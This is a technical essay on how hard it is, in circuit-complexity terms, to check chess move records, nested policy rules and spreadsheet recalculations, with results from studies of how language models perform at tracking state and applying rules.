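To find what stood on a square before a given half-move, a clerk looks for the latest earlier entry that touched the square. If a piece arrived in that entry, it is still there. If a piece left, the square is empty. If no entry touched the square, it still has its starting contents. Sixty-four clerks, one per square, can rebuild the board as it stood before one half-move. With 64 clerks for each half-move, they can rebuild every board in the game at once. Fixed rules then determine whether each half-move was legal: the piece must be able to move that way, its path must be clear, and the move must leave its own king safe.

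The record might name the wrong piece, for example "Qa8b7" when a rook stands on a8, so the clerks also check that the named piece was on its source square. Each rebuilt board is correct as long as the moves before it were legal. So if every half-move passes, the whole game is legal. If some fail, the earliest failure is a real illegal move, since everything before it passed. No clerk has to wait for the verdict on an earlier move, so the check is in AC0.

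The special rules of chess need only small additions.

- Castling moves a king and a rook in one turn. The king's move of two squares determines the rook's move, so the clerks treat all four squares as touched. A player may castle only if neither piece has moved, which means that no earlier entry has touched either of their home squares. This part is as easy in UCI as in long notation.
- An en passant capture takes a pawn that has just advanced two squares, as if it had advanced only one. The captured pawn disappears from a square that the entry doesn't mention. A clerk can recognise the capture from the entry and the one before it, because the right to make it lasts for only one half-move.
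- Promotion turns a pawn that reaches the last row into another piece. All these move notations name the new piece, even UCI, which writes "e7e8q" for a new queen. The clerks record that piece as the one that arrived.
- Repetition allows a player to claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. After rebuilding every board, the clerks can compare each group of three. A single full position isn't enough for this, because it contains no earlier boards.

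Whoever writes the record during the game can see each piece and name it without extra work. Adding the names later is as hard as the original job, because in the rook-and-queens game you have to know where the rook is at every step. A program can easily add them by replaying the moves. It can also print the full position after each move, so a grader can check every step on its own.

### Standard notation

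Standard notation falls between these cases, and how hard it is to check appears to be an open question. Merrill and colleagues say only that it may make tracking easier. Their reduction doesn't work for it, because the translator would have to write "R" or "Q" in each entry, which requires knowing where the rook is. But another reduction might work, so this doesn't prove the job is shallow.

A grader can look up where a piece landed as easily in standard notation as in long notation, but standard notation usually omits the square the piece came from. To tell whether a knight is still on c3, the grader must know whether a later "Ne4" was played from c3 or from another square.

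Many of the missing starting squares are easy to recover. Each side has one king and, before any promotion, one queen, so each moves from the square given in its previous entry. A side's two bishops stay on opposite colours, so the colour of the target square shows which one moved. If a side has two knights, one of them is on the target square of the latest knight entry. If the next knight entry's target is one jump from there, the same knight usually moved again; otherwise, the other one did. When both could have made the move, standard notation adds a letter or number to show which did.

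The exceptions involve other pieces. A knight may be one jump from the target but unable to move because it shields its own king, and then the notation adds nothing to distinguish it from the knight that moved. A rook's path may also be blocked. To find the source square, the grader then needs to know where those other pieces were, and their source squares may be missing too. It is unclear whether a fixed number of rounds can always resolve these dependencies.

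### Draw rules and the length of real games

The reduction ignores the draw rules that force real games to end. Under the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a game is drawn automatically when a position occurs for the fifth time, or after 75 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move. Players may claim a draw earlier, at the third occurrence or after 50 such moves.

The rook-and-queens game contains no captures and no pawn moves. Twelve swaps take 144 half-moves, so the 75-move rule ends the game during the thirteenth swap. Repetition may end it sooner. Because the queens look alike, only five boards are possible between swaps, one for each place the rook can be, so some board must occur for the third time within ten swaps.

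Captures or pawn moves between the swaps would restart both counts, but a game can include only a limited number of them. Sixteen pawns can make at most six moves each, and players can capture at most 30 pieces, which allows at most 126 restarts. No game can therefore last longer than 127 × 150 = 19,050 half-moves. This limit makes the number of possible games finite, so a single enormous circuit could store the verdict on every one. NC1-hardness concerns inputs of unbounded length, so the objection is correct for games that obey the automatic draw rules.

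The result still holds for records in which play may continue past a draw, and for the narrower question of whether a move obeys the rules for moving pieces. Chess software usually checks this from the current position without considering draws. For tournament games, the construction still shows how a short, legal series of moves can hide which piece is where, but it doesn't give a length at which graders should begin to fail. Ordinary games are also short. If each UCI entry is turned into a table showing which old square supplies the contents of each new one, merging the tables in pairs covers 128 half-moves in seven rounds, apart from the special moves. A model with a modest number of layers could do this.

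### What models learn from game records

Toshniwal and colleagues measured the effect of naming the piece. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on human games, some in UCI and others in long notation. In each of 1,000 test positions, 51 to 100 half-moves into a game, the model received the square of the piece about to move and had to give a square the piece could legally reach.

After training on 15,000 games, the UCI model gave a legal square 74.0% of the time and the long-notation model 87.0%. In 168 of its errors, the UCI model chose a move that the kind of piece being moved can never make, while the long-notation model did this once. Naming the pieces didn't help with blocked paths, which caused 48 errors in UCI and 99 in long notation. After training on 200,000 games, the UCI model gave a legal square 97.7% of the time and the long-notation model 98.2%, and the UCI model made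 only one error involving the kind of piece. On human games of this length, more training largely made up for the lack of piece names in UCI.

Human games make the test easier, however, because pieces tend to stand in familiar places. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, compared them with games of random legal moves. They trained four kinds of model on 10 million human games in UCI notation. After every half-move, a model had to give the full position in 75 parts: the 64 squares, the side to move, the castling and en passant rights, and the counters. The task did not include the history needed to detect repetition. One set of 10,000 random games matched the human test games in length, with an average of 69 half-moves. The original random games averaged 328. The table gives the percentage of positions that each transformer got entirely right.

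| Transformer | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, original lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 million parameters | 26.69 | 12.38 | 2.63 |
| 2 layers, 8 million | 74.44 | 39.10 | 8.58 |
| 4 layers, 18 million | 99.86 | 92.51 | 59.45 |
| 6 layers, 37 million | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |

The six-layer model tracked 99.61% of the human games without error, but only 76.62% of the random games of the same lengths. It seems to have learned a method that works well on the kinds of positions people reach and less well on others. Every move in the random games also appeared in training, so unfamiliar moves can't explain the difference. The model had not simply memorised human openings either, since it scored 99.95% on human positions whose preceding moves were new to it.

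Accuracy also fell with length. In the original random games, the six-layer transformer got 99.99% of positions right in the first 20 half-moves, 89.75% between 80 and 100, and 0.04% between 400 and 420. This looks like the failure the theory predicts, but it could have other causes. Human games rarely last that long, so the model had little training on games of that length, and some of its errors were in the move counters rather than on the board. Mamba-3, a recurrent model designed to track state better, did best on both random sets but also fell to 20.74% between 400 and 420. The larger transformers were wider as well as deeper, so their higher scores don't isolate the effect of depth.

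### Illegal moves under pressure

An opponent that tries to provoke illegal moves can be a harder test than one that plays at random. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers of 12 layers each on UCI records, then had each play Black against opponents that made only legal moves. One opponent moved at random. Another used the model's own probabilities to choose the move that made some illegal reply most likely.

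One of the models was trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games. It made an illegal move in 17.2% of games when it also chose White's moves, with any illegal ones corrected. That rose to 67.3% against the random opponent and 97.2% against the hostile one. A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 10.7% of games against the random opponent, but all 24 models made some illegal moves. A good legality score on typical games therefore gives little assurance about games chosen to cause errors.

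These figures are also an imperfect guide to grading. Grading could be harder than playing, because a grader has to rule on the move in the record, while a player can choose any move that looks safe. It could also be easier, because a grader only has to say yes or no and doesn't have to come up with a move.

### General-purpose language models

In *MET-Bench*, Cohen and Mooney (2026) gave general-purpose models a starting position and ten UCI moves from a real game, asked for the final position, and scored the answers square by square. So few squares change in ten moves that repeating the starting position scores 74.9%.

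Answering directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 96.1% of squares right, or about two and a half wrong squares per board. GPT-4o got 91.6%, and GPT-4o-mini got 75.6%, barely above the baseline. When asked to reason step by step before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to 99.5% and GPT-4.1 rose from 85.6% to 98.1%, but GPT-4o-mini fell to 67.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus, a newer model that reasons before answering, reached 99.9%. On sequences of up to 100 moves, models trained to reason lost little accuracy, while the others declined sharply.

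The same benchmark includes a game with a ball under one of three cups. After ten swaps, every model that answered directly scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. In theory, this job is easier than following UCI moves, because tracking three cups is a shallow check. Unchanged squares and the many chess games in the training data probably explain much of the high chess scores.

Familiarity with a position matters even when a model doesn't have to track the game. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models by giving them a full position and asking for the best move. The test used 500 common opening positions, 500 positions reached by 20 random half-moves, and 500 with pieces placed at random. The rate of illegal moves rose sharply as the positions became less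 familiar, though the rules were the same. Checking legality from a full position requires little computational depth in the complexity-theory sense, so a lack of depth can't explain these errors.

Language models may also do better with standard notation because it is more familiar, even though it omits more source squares. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), language models made fewer illegal moves in standard notation than in UCI. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B learned chess from further training in standard notation but did much worse in UCI. Both papers suggest that the models had seen far more standard notation in their training data. Long notation removes the theoretical obstacle for a grader built on a general-purpose model, but writing it in an unfamiliar format could offset some of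 the expected gain in accuracy.

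## Are nested eligibility and policy rules hard to apply?

Applying a rule to one applicant involves no sequence of events, unlike following a chess game. But rules can nest, so the outcome of one clause can depend on the outcomes of the clauses inside it. Applying them is NC1-hard if the nesting has no limit, but a shallow check is enough for any fixed limit. A shallow check is also enough for a chain of exceptions of any length.

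### From a refund rule to a formula

Suppose a shop refunds a customer who has a receipt or a card record, provided that one of these holds:

- the customer returned the item unused and within 30 days; or
- the item is faulty, unless the customer broke it.

As a Boolean formula, the rule is (receipt OR card record) AND ((unused AND within 30 days) OR (faulty AND NOT broken by customer)).

Mina has a card record but no receipt. She returned an unused toaster after 45 days. It is faulty, and she didn't break it.

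| Level | Clause | Value for Mina |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | receipt OR card record | true |
| 1 | unused AND within 30 days | false |
| 1 | faulty AND NOT broken by customer | true |
| 2 | either ground for a refund | true |
| 3 | the whole rule | true |

Mina gets her refund under the rule, which has three levels. Three clerks can evaluate the first-level clauses at the same time, but the second level needs two of their results first. An "and" directly inside another "and" doesn't add a level, because one clerk can check both lists together. "Not" doesn't add one either, because it can be moved inward to the individual conditions. For example, "not both A and B" means "not A or not B".

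### The formula value problem

Once the facts are filled in, a rule contains only "true", "false" and connectives. The Boolean formula value problem is to decide whether such a formula is true. Buss (1987) proved in *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME* that this problem is complete for a strict version of NC1.

Formula evaluation is hard because every problem in NC1 reduces to it. Copying every gate whose result is used more than once turns an NC1 circuit of depth d into a formula with at most 2^d inputs, which is polynomial because d is logarithmic. Filling in the circuit's input values then gives a formula with the same answer as the circuit. Buss, Cook and colleagues (1990) show in *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation* that a very simple procedure can work out any symbol of this formula from its position, so the translation doesn't evaluate the circuit.

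The formulas in their proof are perfectly balanced, meaning that every connective joins two parts of equal height. The depth of these formulas grows only with the logarithm of their length, so hard rules don't have to nest very deeply, but the nesting does have to keep growing as the rules get longer. *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) points out that Buss's result holds without "not", so rules made only of "and" and "or", with no exceptions, can be just as hard.

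Every formula can be evaluated in NC1, though this is less obvious. A rule with 1,000 conditions might nest hundreds of levels deep, so working outwards from the innermost clause would take hundreds of rounds. In 1971 Spira found a faster method. He chose a clause containing between a third and two thirds of the rule and evaluated it while also evaluating the rest of the rule twice, once assuming the clause is true and once assuming it is false. The clause's value then determines which result to keep. Repeating this on each piece takes about 17 rounds for 1,000 conditions. Buss showed how to find suitable clauses quickly enough for NC1. Later work showed that even a TC0 circuit can rewrite any formula as an equivalent one of logarithmic depth, so the difficult part of applying a deeply nested rule is evaluating it after it has been flattened.

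The limit on fixed-depth transformers applies here too, but *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) shows that it is enough for the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer still fails on some formulas even with any polynomial number of blank tokens as extra room. A model that combines attention with a suitable recurrent layer can succeed.

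### Rules with limited nesting

If no rule is nested more than six levels deep, six rounds are enough however many conditions there are. Each clause gets one gate with as many inputs as it needs, and all the gates on a level run in parallel. The grader also has to identify which clause each condition belongs to. Legal numbering such as "2(b)(iii)" shows this directly, which puts the job in AC0. If the rules use plain brackets instead, threshold gates can count the open brackets at each point, which keeps the job in TC0.

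Clauses such as "at least two of the following" are easy to check in one pass. For ten documents, the grader can check all 45 pairs and accept if both documents in any pair are present. "At least half of the adults in the household" requires counting, which a threshold gate can do. Rules that nest such clauses to a fixed depth stay within TC0. *Theories for TC0 and Other Small Complexity Classes* includes a theorem that formulas combining ordinary logic with "at least k" define exactly the problems in TC0.

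A grader that always applies the same short rule book has an even easier job, because the formula never changes. The hardness result applies to graders that receive the rules along with the case, where the rules can be any size. It also assumes that each clause is used once, because reusing a definition in many clauses turns the formula into a circuit.

### Chains of exceptions

A chain of the form "A, unless B, unless C" is a shallow check at any length, even though each exception adds a level of nesting. This is our own derivation, not a published result.

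*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) gives the example of an insurance clause that covers building projects and is modelled on London market wording. Each condition below reverses the effect of the one before it.

| Number | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a defective part has led to damage to other property | covered |
| 2 | the damage was done in order to reach the defect | not covered |
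| 3 | the project is worth at least £100 million | covered |
| 4 | the defect is in the design | not covered |
| 5 | the project is worth at least £500 million | covered |

A grader can start at the top and find the first false condition. It has no effect, and the conditions after it don't matter because they could only decide whether it is cancelled. The true condition just above it therefore stands and cancels the one above that, which leaves the next one up in force, and so on. The damage is covered exactly when the unbroken run of true conditions from the top has odd length.

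Suppose builders on a £200 million project damage a sound wall to reach a design defect. The first four conditions are true and the fifth is false, so the run of true conditions has length four and the claim fails. If the defect is in the materials, the run has length three and the claim succeeds. On a £500 million project with a design defect, all five conditions are true and the claim succeeds. All three verdicts match the study's answer key.

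If you read the conditions from last to first, each true one flips the verdict and each false one sets it to "does not apply", like the lamp with a switch and a master button. Each condition can have its own clerk, who checks that the condition is false, that all the earlier ones are true, and that its number is even. The rule applies if any clerk finds all three. One more clerk handles the case where every condition is true. This check is in AC0 if the conditions are numbered. Otherwise the clerks have to count them, which puts it in TC0.

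Chains that mix "unless" with "and" and "or" are also shallow, as long as each step adds a single condition to one nested remainder. A false condition settles an "and", and a true one settles an "or". The verdict therefore depends only on the first condition that settles its step and the number of "unless" reversals above it, which threshold gates can count. In the balanced formulas from the hardness proof, both parts of each clause contain nested clauses, so the grader has to evaluate a whole part before it can settle the clause.

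### How deeply real rules nest

Published measurements of logical nesting in law are hard to find. *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (2025) measures the depth of the document's hierarchy, from titles down to subsections. This differs from logical depth, since a list of alternatives five headings down is still a single "or". Other work describes logical nesting without measuring it. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for law, finds a default case followed by exceptions throughout US law and in other legal systems. *Law Smells* (2021) treats nested conditionals as a drafting problem it calls "complicated logic".

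One can count the levels of nesting in provisions that researchers have translated into logic. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) turned about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into some 500 rules in the programming language Prolog, and ran about 150 of them on a small computer. Section 1(1) has two levels. It makes a person a citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and either parent was a citizen or settled there. Section 11 grants citizenship to certain people, subject to an exception that has its own "unless", which is a chain of the kind above. The full depth is greater because the Act defines terms such as "settled" elsewhere.

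The Act also comes close to unlimited nesting, because a parent's citizenship can depend on a grandparent's, and so on back. Every generation adds an "and" and an "or", and doubles the number of ancestors. But only the "or" joins two nested parts, so the rule reduces to a single condition. Leaving dates and other routes aside, a person qualifies exactly when some ancestor was settled or held citizenship on other grounds, and everyone in the line down from that ancestor was born in the country under the Act. Clerks who know each ancestor's place in the family tree can check all the lines at once. To write a hard rule, a drafter would have to join nested parts with "and" at some levels and "or" at others, and keep adding levels. The Act also took effect only in January 1983, so few families have more than two or three generations born under it.

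### Tests of language models

If real rules nest this little, the theory gives no reason to expect a single-pass grader to fail on them. Yet Simpson and colleagues found errors on rules with three levels of exceptions. They wrote 225 scenarios for four sets of rules and tested eight models, though not every model on every set. Each model received the full rules and the applicant's details as labelled fields, such as age and flight hours. It had to give a true-or-false verdict before its reasoning, so writing out the reasoning could not help it reach the verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in March 2026.

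| Rules | Scenarios | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK citizenship, knowledge of life in the UK | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| UK citizenship, English language | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.7 |
| Invented law on spacecraft crews | 68 | 100 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 75.0 |
| Insurance clause | 58 | 96.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The two harder sets have longer chains of exceptions, but they also differ in other ways. For example, their rules are invented, while the first two sets use real British rules, which may have been in the models' training data. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of nesting.

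The spacecraft rule requires crew members to have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. As a formula, this is (500 hours AND licence) OR (60 or over AND NOT orbital) OR 1,000 hours, which has only two levels. Both Claude models wrongly rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence in all three runs. Rejection would be correct if the 1,000-hour clause only cancelled the restriction on orbital missions, as it would in a pure chain. The models may therefore have attached that clause to the wrong part of the rule, then evaluated the resulting rule correctly.

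Simpson and colleagues name two types of error. In "exemption anchoring", a model finds that the main route has failed and gives too little weight to the alternatives. In "exception chain collapse", it nests the exceptions wrongly. The error in the 59-year-old's case could be either type. A third kind of mistake is unrelated to nesting. In March, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected the insurance claim for a design defect on a £500 million project but accepted the same claim at £800 million. Every condition has the same truth value in both cases, so the error probably came from comparing the project's value with the threshold.

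Telling Claude Opus 4.6 to consider every exemption separately reduced its wrongful rejections on the spacecraft rules from seven to four but also led to 20 wrongful acceptances. A month later, with the original prompt, the model still named Claude Opus 4.6 had risen to 98.5%, while Sonnet had fallen to 88.2%. GPT-5.4 now got every insurance scenario right. The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios, including one in which the project was large enough for extra cover but the claim had already failed an earlier condition. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on its default setting all accepted the claim. GPT-5.4 did no extended reasoning on that setting. When set to reason briefly first, it got all 20 right.

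These results warrant some caution. The study comes from Aethis, a company developing a rule engine as an alternative to letting language models decide. The authors wrote the answer key themselves, and no insurance specialist checked the insurance part.

### Where the errors come from

Evaluating a formula assumes that the truth of each condition is already known. In practice, someone has to find the facts in documents and decide what vague terms mean. Sergot and colleagues found that vague phrases in the British Nationality Act, such as "good character", occur only at the lowest level, so each can be treated as a single condition without changing the formula's structure. Their program included the condition in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

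Missing facts can cause more trouble. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as having a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", so a baby whose parents are unknown is a citizen. A translation that treats "not known to have a qualifying parent" as "has no qualifying parent" would wrongly deny that baby citizenship.

Benchmarks contain mistakes of their own, which have to be removed before model errors can be divided among these causes. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks of rule application and rescored the answers of three models, Haiku 5.5, GPT6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B. On 96 tax questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejected every correct answer of zero. Fixing both faults raised the models' scores from 8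 or 9 correct answers to between 87 and 91. At least 89% of each model's apparent errors came from the scorer.

The effect was smaller in RuleArena Tax, a set of 300 tax calculations. The program that produced the reference answers did not follow an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gave a negative result. In one case it calculated a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting 27 reference answers removed 16% of Haiku's apparent errors, 24% of Gemma's and 34% of Luna's.

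Wrong intermediate results can also mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly. In an adapted set of 69 bankruptcy questions, Haiku got all 69 right when given no intermediate amounts, but only 50 when given the benchmark's own, some of which were too low. With recalculated amounts, it got 68 right. The other two models also got all 69 right without intermediate amounts.

After the corrections, the models still failed on 5% to 9% of the LegalBench questions and 13% to 27% of the RuleArena ones. These errors include misread facts, misapplied rules and faulty arithmetic, which the audit doesn't separate. The spacecraft test comes closer to measuring rule application alone, because it gave the facts as fields and its main conditions were plain numbers or categories. Claude Opus 4.6's 10% error rate and GPT-5-mini's 25% on that test must therefore come mostly from misreading the rules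 or evaluating them wrongly. But the tests used different models and rules, so subtracting one error rate from another wouldn't show how much of the error comes from reading documents.

A better experiment would give a model the same cases in three forms: the original documents, a list of extracted facts, and a list saying which conditions are true. The drop in errors from the first form to the second would show how many errors come from finding the facts, and the drop from the second to the third how many come from judging the conditions. Errors on the third form would come from the structure of the rule alone. Some existing designs separate some of these sources of error. *SafePyramid* (2026) adds exceptions and conditional rules to a set of base rules, and its checklist excludes words such as "reasonable" and "excessive" to leave little to interpretation. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language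 model to split a written policy into separate conditions. A classifier judges each condition without seeing the rest of the policy, and ordinary code combines the answers. When the final verdict is wrong, one can check whether the classifier misjudged a condition or the code combined the answers wrongly.

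## When does rechecking a spreadsheet take more than adding up columns?

Rechecking a spreadsheet is shallow if every result is only a few formulas away from the inputs, or if the long columns are only added up. It gets harder when the formulas form long chains, each using earlier results. Any number of formulas can use the same calculated cell, whereas a policy rule normally uses each clause once, and this reuse can make rechecking as hard as any problem in P.

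### How a spreadsheet recalculates

A cell contains either an input or a formula that cites other cells. Suppose a shop keeps this sheet.

| Cell | Contents | Value | Calculated in round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 40 | 40 | input |
| Price | 5 | 5 | input |
| Rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | input |
| Sales | Units × Price | 200 | 1 |
| Tax | Sales × Rate | 40 | 2 |
| Total | Sales + Tax | 240 | 3 |

A spreadsheet's dependency graph has an arrow from each cell to every formula that uses it. The arrows normally don't form a loop, so the cells can be put in an order where each formula comes after the cells it needs.

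Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* describes recalculation in three stages. Excel works out which cells depend on which, lists the formulas in an order called the calculation chain, and evaluates them in that order. If it reaches a formula that needs a value it hasn't calculated yet, it moves that formula down the list. If Sales, Tax and Total depend directly or indirectly on Price, and someone changes Price, Excel marks those three cells as "dirty" and recalculates only them. If a cell depends on itself, Excel warns the user. Since 2007, Excel has also been able to calculate independent parts of the chain at the same time.

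Excel saves the calculation chain, the order in which it calculates cells, in the workbook so that it doesn't have to find a good order again each time, according to Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata*. The chain gives only the order, not which cells depend on which, as Microsoft's *Working with the Calculation Chain* explains. A grader who knows the order still has to do the calculation.

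### Checking one cell or the whole calculation

"Is this total right?" can mean two different jobs.

- The local check. Input: one cell's formula, the displayed values of the cells it cites, and a claimed value. Output: yes if the formula gives the claimed value, otherwise no.
- The full recheck. Input: all the inputs and formulas in the sheet, without any calculated values, and a claimed value for one final cell. Output: yes if the inputs lead to that value, otherwise no.

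The local check for Total is 200 + 40 = 240. Threshold gates can add, multiply and divide in constant depth, so a shallow circuit can do the local check for any formula with limited nesting.

A local check of Total can pass even when Total is wrong. If Sales wrongly shows 220 and Tax shows 44, a Total of 264 is still their sum. Checking every cell this way would expose the error in Sales, so the displayed values can serve as a certificate for the whole sheet. Displayed values can also be out of date. In Excel's manual calculation mode, Total still shows 240 after a price change until the user recalculates.

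### Formula or circuit

If formulas refer to each calculated cell at most once, you can replace each reference to one with the formula behind it and get a single formula about as long as the sheet. Rechecking the whole sheet then means evaluating that formula, which is NC1-hard if nesting has no limit, as it was for policy rules. Spreadsheets also link cells by name instead of with brackets, and following the names can itself be hard. If many cells only copy another cell, as in `=B7`, finding the original value is the arrow problem again, which is L-hard.

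The shop's sheet is a circuit, because Tax and Total both use Sales. Writing Total out in full gives Units × Price + Units × Price × Rate, which calculates Sales twice. That adds little work here, but in a longer sheet the copies multiply. Suppose each row of a column adds the row above to itself, as in `=A1+A1`. The spreadsheet does only thirty additions for thirty such rows, but the expanded formula refers to the first cell 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 times.

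A column with a huge expansion can still be easy to check. This one just multiplies its first cell by 2^30, which a grader can do directly. The evidence that no such shortcut works for every sheet comes from the circuit value problem, which is to decide whether a given Boolean circuit outputs "true" on given inputs. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that this problem is P-complete, as *A Generalization of Spira's Theorem and Circuits with Small Segregators or Separators* notes. A spreadsheet can contain any such circuit, with one cell for each gate, using the functions AND, OR and NOT, so the full recheck is P-hard. For sheets of true-or-false values, it is also in P, and therefore P-complete, because evaluating the cells in order takes polynomial time.

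The textbook proof that circuit evaluation is P-complete lays out the run of any polynomial-time program on a simple computer like a spreadsheet, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory location. Each cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours, so one short formula, copied across and down, reproduces the whole run. The last row contains the program's answer. Each cell's value is used in up to three cells in the next row, so the sheet reuses its results throughout.

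If TC0 and P differ, no single-pass grader can do the full recheck correctly on every sheet. This is a weaker assumption than TC0 and NC1 differing. Merging steps in pairs, which works for the rooms, doesn't seem to help here. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer whose depth grows with log n can track any system with finitely many states and determine whether two points on a map are connected. Such a transformer could evaluate every circuit only if all problems in P had circuits of logarithmic depth with threshold gates, which few theorists expect.

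Memory is also an obstacle. Dawar points out in *Complexity Theory* that if the circuit value problem were in L, then L would equal P, and if it were in NL, then NL would equal P. Evaluating s cells in order may require remembering most of their values. A 2025 result by Ryan Williams implies that about √s memory is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Shalunov (2025) gives a more direct method of evaluation in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*. For a million cells, √s is 1,000, which is still far more than a fixed number of pointers to cells.

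The textbook proof needs a sheet that can grow in both rows and columns. If each row has a fixed number of true-or-false cells and cites only the row above, it has a fixed number of possible states. The merging method then shows that rechecking the sheet is in NC1, however often formulas cite the same cell.

### Common patterns

Most everyday columns are much easier to recheck than the worst case. In this table, column B contains the changes or events, and column C contains the running result.

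| Pattern | Example | Full recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Column total | `=SUM(B2:B1001)` | TC0 |
| Lookup in a list of inputs | `=VLOOKUP(B2,prices,2,FALSE)` | AC0 |
| A fixed number of columns, each using only those to its left | sales, then tax, then total, on every row | TC0 |
| Running balance | `=C1+B2` | TC0 |
| Running balance that can't go below zero | `=MAX(0,C1+B2)` | TC0 |
| Status that events can rearrange, with five or more values | `=INDEX(table,C1,B2)` | NC1-hard |
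| True-or-false cells that can cite any earlier cells | `=AND(A7,D3)` | P-complete |

Checking a lookup is like checking the ticket log, except that the grader needs the first matching row instead of the latest. A column that uses only the columns to its left takes one round to check, however many rows there are.

Threshold gates can calculate every balance in a running-balance column at once, because each is a separate sum. The balance in row 600, for example, is the starting balance plus the first 599 changes. This is true even when each row's formula uses the row before, which makes the dependency graph as deep as the column is long. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives the addition of whole numbers as a standard example of a word problem, but its four levels cover only finite collections of updates, and a balance can grow without limit.

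Running totals that restart are also shallow. *Efficient and Compact Spreadsheet Formula Graphs* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows a real column of 6,947 IF formulas. Each formula refers to the cell above it, the cell to its left, and the column A entries in its own row and the previous row. A subtotal that restarts whenever column A changes would refer to the same cells. To check one row, a grader finds the latest restart and adds the amounts from there to that row.

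### A balance that cannot go below zero

A floor at zero acts like one of the two walls that stopped the walker on a line of squares. With a floor and no upper limit, a formula gives each balance directly.

Let P_k be the starting balance plus the first k changes, ignoring the floor. Suppose the floor has added M units in total before change k. The balance after that change would then be P_k + M. This is negative exactly when P_k is below −M, and in that case the floor raises the balance to zero, which makes the total added −P_k. So the floor adds something only when P_k reaches a new low below zero, and the total added always equals the depth of the lowest point so far. This gives

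balance after n changes = P_n − min(0, P_1, …, P_n).

The table tests the formula on the changes −3, +5, −7 and +2, starting from 0.

| Change | Sum without the floor | Lowest so far, counting 0 | Sum minus lowest | Balance calculated row by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | 2 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| −7 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | −3 | −5 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns agree, while just adding the changes would give −3. A grader can calculate all the sums at once, find the lowest by comparing every pair, and subtract it. This takes the same number of rounds for any number of rows, so the check is in TC0.

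### A status column

A single status column can be harder to check than any of these balances. Suppose each row has an event code from 1 to 10 and a status from 1 to 5, which it looks up in a fixed table using the previous row's status and its own event code. Each event swaps two statuses. For example, event 3 changes status 1 to 4 and status 4 to 1, and leaves the others alone.

The status then moves like one person in the rooms, so the full recheck is NC1-hard.

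Status columns in real spreadsheets are usually simpler because an event such as "shipped" sets the status regardless of what it was before, as in the ticket log. With four or fewer statuses, the full recheck is shallow for any table.

### Depth and reuse in real workbooks

Most real formulas are close to their inputs. In *Enron versus EUSES*, Jansen (2015) measured path depth, the length of the longest chain of cell references behind a formula, in two collections of workbooks. One has more than 15,000 workbooks from the email archive of the energy company Enron, which became public during the investigation after its bankruptcy. The other, the EUSES corpus, has about 4,500, mostly from the public web.

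| Measure per formula | Collection | Median | Third quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path depth | Enron | 1 | 2 | 1,205 |
| Path depth | EUSES | 1 | 2 | 273 |
| Cells behind it, directly or indirectly | Enron | 3 | 18 | 22,702 |
| Cells behind it, directly or indirectly | EUSES | 4 | 15 | 6,536 |

A grader could therefore recheck about three quarters of these formulas from the inputs in at most two rounds, even if the formulas share calculated cells. The figures exclude formulas that only copy another cell. These copies make up 35% of formulas in the Enron workbooks and 22% in EUSES. Most had a path depth of one, so long chains of copies seem to be rare.

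A deeply nested formula can be easier to check than it looks. The most deeply nested one in the Enron workbooks had 106 levels, but it only added 105 typed numbers.

Tang and colleagues studied larger workbooks, 593 from Enron with at least 10,000 dependencies each and 2,238 from the code-sharing site GitHub. Some were very deep, with chains of up to 200,000 links. Columns in which each cell refers to the one above or below it accounted for about 2% of the dependencies in the Enron files and 3% in the GitHub files. The measurements don't show how many of these columns are running balances and how many do something harder.

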